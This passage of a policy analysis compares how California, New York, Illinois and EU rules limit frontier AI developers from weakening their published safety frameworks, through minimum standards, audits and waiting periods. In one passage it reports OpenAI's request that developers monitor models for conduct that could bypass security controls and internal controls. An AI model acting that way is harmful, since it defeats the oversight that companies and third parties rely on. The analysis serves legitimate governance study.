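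*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, argues that early choices about governance have lasting effects. It recommends that lawmakers be able to adjust legal thresholds, or replace the measure behind them, as the technology changes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists regular updating of safety frameworks among the features that state and international laws share.

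The evidence for this position is mostly historical. The California report draws on case studies of the early internet, consumer products and the energy industry, none of which involved safety documents that companies write for themselves. The companies' own experience supports the position more directly. OpenAI's thresholds largely dated from 2023, and Anthropic found that readers understood one of its thresholds in two incompatible ways, so a law that froze either text would have preserved a mistake.

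A rule that only made weakening harder would probably make the first versions of frameworks weaker. If a company must pay a penalty for breaking a promise and cannot easily withdraw it, its lawyers are likely to advise it to promise less, or to use words like "as appropriate". The statutory frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI are consistent with this, since both are looser than the companies' voluntary policies. But two companies are weak evidence, and both might have written cautious legal documents under any law.

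The argument against letting developers freely revise their frameworks starts with SB 53's lack of a minimum safety standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that if a company identified a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk. The group quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". It also quotes the California report, which supporters of flexibility rely on. That report concluded from the history of the tobacco industry that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent parties must verify what companies claim.

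Competition makes the lack of a minimum more serious. Suppose one company runs ten safety tests on each model and its rival runs six. The first company decides its tests take too long and cuts them to six. The rival, having lost its speed advantage, cuts to four, and the first company does the same. Each company publishes every change on time with a truthful reason, so neither violates SB 53. OpenAI's clause on rivals would slow this process because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the company it is responding to, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards each time a rival did.

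No study has shown a full race of this kind among AI developers. The best evidence of the pressure comes from the companies' own statements. Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause by pointing to competitors with weaker protections. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill on AI auditors. He compared frontier models to aircraft, and argued that qualified outsiders should test the largest ones for four dangers and that the government should block or reverse a release that fails. Amodei has an interest in binding rules because they would also restrain his rivals, but his position is hard to reconcile with the view that companies need complete freedom to revise.

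The argument for flexibility is strongest for methods, such as which test measures a model's skill with pathogens, while the argument about competition concerns the level of protection. A law could let a developer replace any test but forbid it to reduce protection, though someone would have to judge whether a change did so.

### How each limit would affect one release

The table applies each proposal to the release that the present laws allow. On 1 March, the example company adopts and publishes a framework without its old promise of outside tests. It gives an honest reason for the change and follows its own amendment procedure. On 10 March, it releases a model that no outsider has tested. Each rule is treated as already in force and applicable to the company.

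| Limit | Would the release be a violation? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release bar in the original RAISE Act | Yes, if the state proved that the model posed an unreasonable risk | Removed in March 2026 |
| Minimum standards under New York's S. 10456 | Yes, if the standards required outside tests | Bill introduced in May 2026; not known to have passed |
| OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | No | Request only |
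| Rules made by New York's new office | Probably not | Power begins on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois audits | No, though an auditor would examine the change | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| Outside verification under New York's S. 10373 | No | Bill introduced in May 2026; not known to have passed |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, because the Code separately calls for outside evaluation | Voluntary code |
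| A 60-day waiting period | Yes | No bill identified |

### Minimum standards

New York's legislature passed a minimum standard in 2025 but later dropped it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the original RAISE Act required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company that weakened its protocol too far would have broken the first requirement, even if it announced the change openly. Its framework would also have been no defence if it released a model that posed such risks.

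The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole article. In the New York State Senate's text of the replacement, the only bar on releasing a model applies to a large developer that has not filed its ownership statement or paid its share of the office's costs, regardless of the model's risk.

The release bar would have been hard to apply. In negligence law, courts decide what is "unreasonable" by weighing the likelihood and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it, but nobody has reliable figures for the chance that a particular model helps someone build a weapon. In the example, the state would also have to prove the danger of a model that no outsider had tested, although a court might hold the missing test against the company. Developers could reasonably fear that a court would judge their decision in hindsight after an attack. Those are good reasons to prefer specific standards to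 a general one, but New York removed the general standard without replacing it.

Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate, has since proposed restoring a minimum standard through regulation. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would direct the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 requiring frameworks to meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics, the Attorney General, civil society and developers, and review the standards every year.

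This bill would change the legal outcome of a published weakening more directly than any other proposal in the table. A developer could still loosen any commitment that went beyond the standards. If the new framework fell below them, it would probably not be "a compliant document", and the RAISE Act already penalises a failure to publish one. The developer couldn't avoid the standards by leaving a promise out of its first version, which answers the objection that strict rules lead developers to promise less. The standards could also require firm wording, so that a company could not change "will test" to "aims to test".

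One weakness of the bill is that the office would have to consider industry best practices when choosing the level. If the leading companies lowered their standards in 2027, the practices it studied in 2028 would be lower too. The office would also have to consider national and international standards and other jurisdictions' laws, which companies cannot edit. A minimum can also become the norm, because a company that meets it can cite its compliance to anyone who asks for more. The Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers, so it would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who understand frontier models.

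Gounardes introduced the bill on 15 May 2026, late in the legislative session, and the senate sent it to its Committee on Internet and Technology. It doesn't appear to have become law. New York's two-year legislative term ends on 31 December 2026, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, it would have to be reintroduced in 2027.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI became the first major laboratory to ask California to change SB 53. OpenAI's global affairs team published the request on LinkedIn after the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's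 confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

OpenAI did not ask for any change to the publication rule, for limits on what a company may delete, or for a minimum level of protection in frameworks. The company in the example would be as free to drop its outside tests as it is now.

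The request would still have a small indirect effect, because a company can't edit a statute. OpenAI is now free to drop the tougher monitoring it announced in August 2026. If the legislature wrote a monitoring duty into SB 53, OpenAI and its competitors would have to keep monitoring regardless of what their frameworks promised. The proposal would set a minimum standard only for break-ins, so it would not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

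The cost would fall mostly on companies that don't yet monitor their training runs, and OpenAI has said it already does. The request came ten days before the deadline for passing ordinary bills in California's 2025–26 session. No amendment appears to have followed, so the change would need a new bill.

### New York's power to make rules

New York's new office may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. It may also "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the legislature gave sending frameworks to the office as an example. A developer could argue that the office may only consider such requirements, not impose them, but that reading would leave the provision with almost no effect, and the office's general power to make regulations counts against it.

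A rule requiring developers to file every version of their frameworks, with adoption dates, would give the office a complete record, though it would not make weakening a framework unlawful. Investigators could see which version applied on the day of a release, and could compare the first version with the fifth after a series of small edits. Filing a public document would cost a company almost nothing. Unredacted versions are more sensitive, because the act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests but does not mention frameworks. A developer would have to rely on the state's general trade secret exemption to keep the redacted material confidential.

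The office could also use its general power to define "material modification", specify what a justification must contain, or decide which version governs before publication. The last of these would not affect the company in the example, which published first.

The office probably could not go further and set minimum standards without new legislation. New York's courts do not let agencies make basic policy choices that the legislature has left open. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's ban on smoking in many public places, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on one. A developer would point out that the legislature removed the reasonableness standard in 2026, and that S. 10456 would be unnecessary if the office could already restore it. An advance-notice rule is a closer question. The act gives developers 30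 days to publish a material modification, so a rule requiring earlier publication might conflict with it. A private notice to the office on the day of adoption would look more like the additional reporting the legislature had in mind.

From 2028 the office must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and can recommend changes to the act in those reports. If it had collected frameworks for a year, it would be well placed to tell them whether commitments were getting weaker.

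### Outside checks on compliance

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

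The framework rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's. The engrossed text, which predates the governor's signature, includes the same duty to comply and the same 30 days for publishing a material modification. It closes one small gap by requiring the developer to publish the justification on its website. Penalties match New York's, and failing to have an audit is a separate violation.

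The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the compliance duty, the publication rule and the statement rule. The auditor must describe any material deviation and its rationale, and assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor would report that the example company had complied, because it changed its framework properly and then obeyed the new version. The audit would catch other companies, such as one that skipped a promised test without disclosing it or one that published its change six weeks late. Annual audits could even encourage companies to weaken their frameworks, since a company that expects an auditor every year has more reason to remove a difficult promise beforehand.

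The Illinois act does not specify which version of the framework the auditor should test, which matters when a company revises its framework during the year. Suppose a company releases an untested model in April 2028, drops outside testing from its framework on 1 July, and releases another untested model in October. The April release broke the old version, and the October release complied with the new one. An auditor who arrives in December and checks both releases against the current text would find no breach.

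The better reading is that the auditor must judge each release against the version of the framework that governed it. The audit covers the publication rule, and the auditor cannot check whether a company published its modifications on time without knowing what it modified and when. The auditor is also entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act, which should include superseded frameworks. But the act does not require a company to keep old versions that it never redacted, so the auditor may have to request board minutes or internal copies under the general right to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit.

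The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), another Gounardes bill from May 2026, would require similar annual reports from a "third party verifier". Its wording is slightly more helpful on versions, because the verifier must report "any instances of noncompliance", and an instance happens on a particular date. It does not mention the publication rule by name. Three features would make it more useful than the Illinois audit against weakening:

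- The verifier would have to identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail. A company that turned a duty into an aim could pass the compliance test and still receive public criticism for vagueness.
- The verifier would compare the company's public statements about risk and compliance with what it found. If a justification cited delay and the files showed a frightening test result, the report should record the conflict.
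- New York's office and Attorney General could inspect the unredacted report. The engrossed Illinois text gives officials access only to a version with redactions.

From 2029, the bill would let companies use only verifiers that the office had accredited. Like its companion, it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology and does not appear to have become law. In July, Morrison Foerster described Illinois as the first state with mandatory audits, so the bill had not passed by then.

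California has repeatedly considered audits, including in drafts of SB 53, but has required none for frontier developers. The Assembly committee's 2026 analysis quotes an opposition letter in which business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that professional standards were missing. This is a serious practical objection, because an auditor without expertise could certify a weak framework and make it look credible. The company also chooses and pays its own auditor in Illinois and under the New York bill, although neither lets it tie payment to the result.

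Newsom signed two laws together in September 2026 that address part of this objection, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have set minimum standards for audits under any state statute. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The bill became law on 9 September and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

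Neither law changes the result when a developer weakens its framework, because neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The July version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but it ruled out liability solely for failing to meet a standard. A company that bought an assessment could lose some standing if it later cut its safeguards, but it could also choose not to buy another. The laws may matter more later, because a legislature that wanted to add audits to SB 53 could draw on a registry of auditors.

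A federal proposal would address weakening more directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to assess both their compliance and the adequacy of their frameworks. A verifier assessing adequacy could report that a revised framework is worse than the old one, and the licensing body could refer the matter to the Attorney General. Whether an inadequate framework would itself be illegal would depend on the final text. No such statute had passed by early December 2026.

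### Advance notice and waiting periods

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has stricter procedures for revising a framework than either state's law. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to attaching a changelog to every framework update, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the text changed. They must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined.

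The Code allows notice five business days after a company adopts a change, but two other commitments limit how far the change can weaken the framework. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", and they must generally have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe. If the example company deleted its promise of outside tests from its framework, the Code would still require outside evaluation unless an exception applied or the company stopped being a signatory. A company that left the Code would have to show the Commission another way of meeting the AI Act.

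The Code gives the public less information than it gives the regulator, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California's publication rule is better for the public. A developer that uses one document for both systems, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework, has to satisfy both, so a change to its Californian text should also reach officials in Brussels within a week. However, Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, with a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

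An advance-notice rule would go further by making a developer publish a weakening some time before it takes effect. The Illinois act and the two New York bills contain no such rule. American pension law shows how one could work. An employer may significantly reduce the pension benefits its staff will earn in future, but it must generally tell them at least 45 days beforehand, and it cannot take away benefits they have already earned. If it flagrantly ignores the notice rule, the staff can keep the old terms.

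With a 60-day wait, the example company's change of 1 March would take effect on 30 April. The old promise would clearly govern until then, so releasing the model untested on 10 March would breach the compliance duty. The company could run the test, delay the model until 30 April, or pay the penalty. During the wait, customers could ask questions, employees could object, and an Attorney General could look into the stated reason for the change.

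If a test turned out to be useless, or leaked so that models had seen the answers, a two-month wait would force the company to keep running it or delay its releases. An exception for urgent safety reasons would help, but companies would be tempted to use it often. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as weakening, which is difficult when a company drops one safeguard and adds another. The simplest rule would apply the wait to any removed or loosened commitment, whatever else the revision contains, and let improvements take effect at once.

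A company could also get around the rule by publishing notice in January of every commitment it might want to drop that year, then keeping or abandoning each one as its release schedule required. A legislature could prevent this by tying each model to the framework in force when its training began. That would also stop a company from removing a safeguard just after a model has crossed a danger threshold. But a model can take many months to train and stay in use for years, so a company might have to follow several old frameworks at once, including their mistakes.

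A developer could adopt a waiting period without any new law. Its framework could delay any change that loosens a commitment, or that alters or removes the waiting period, until 60 days after the change is published. The developer's duty to comply with its framework would then require it to wait.
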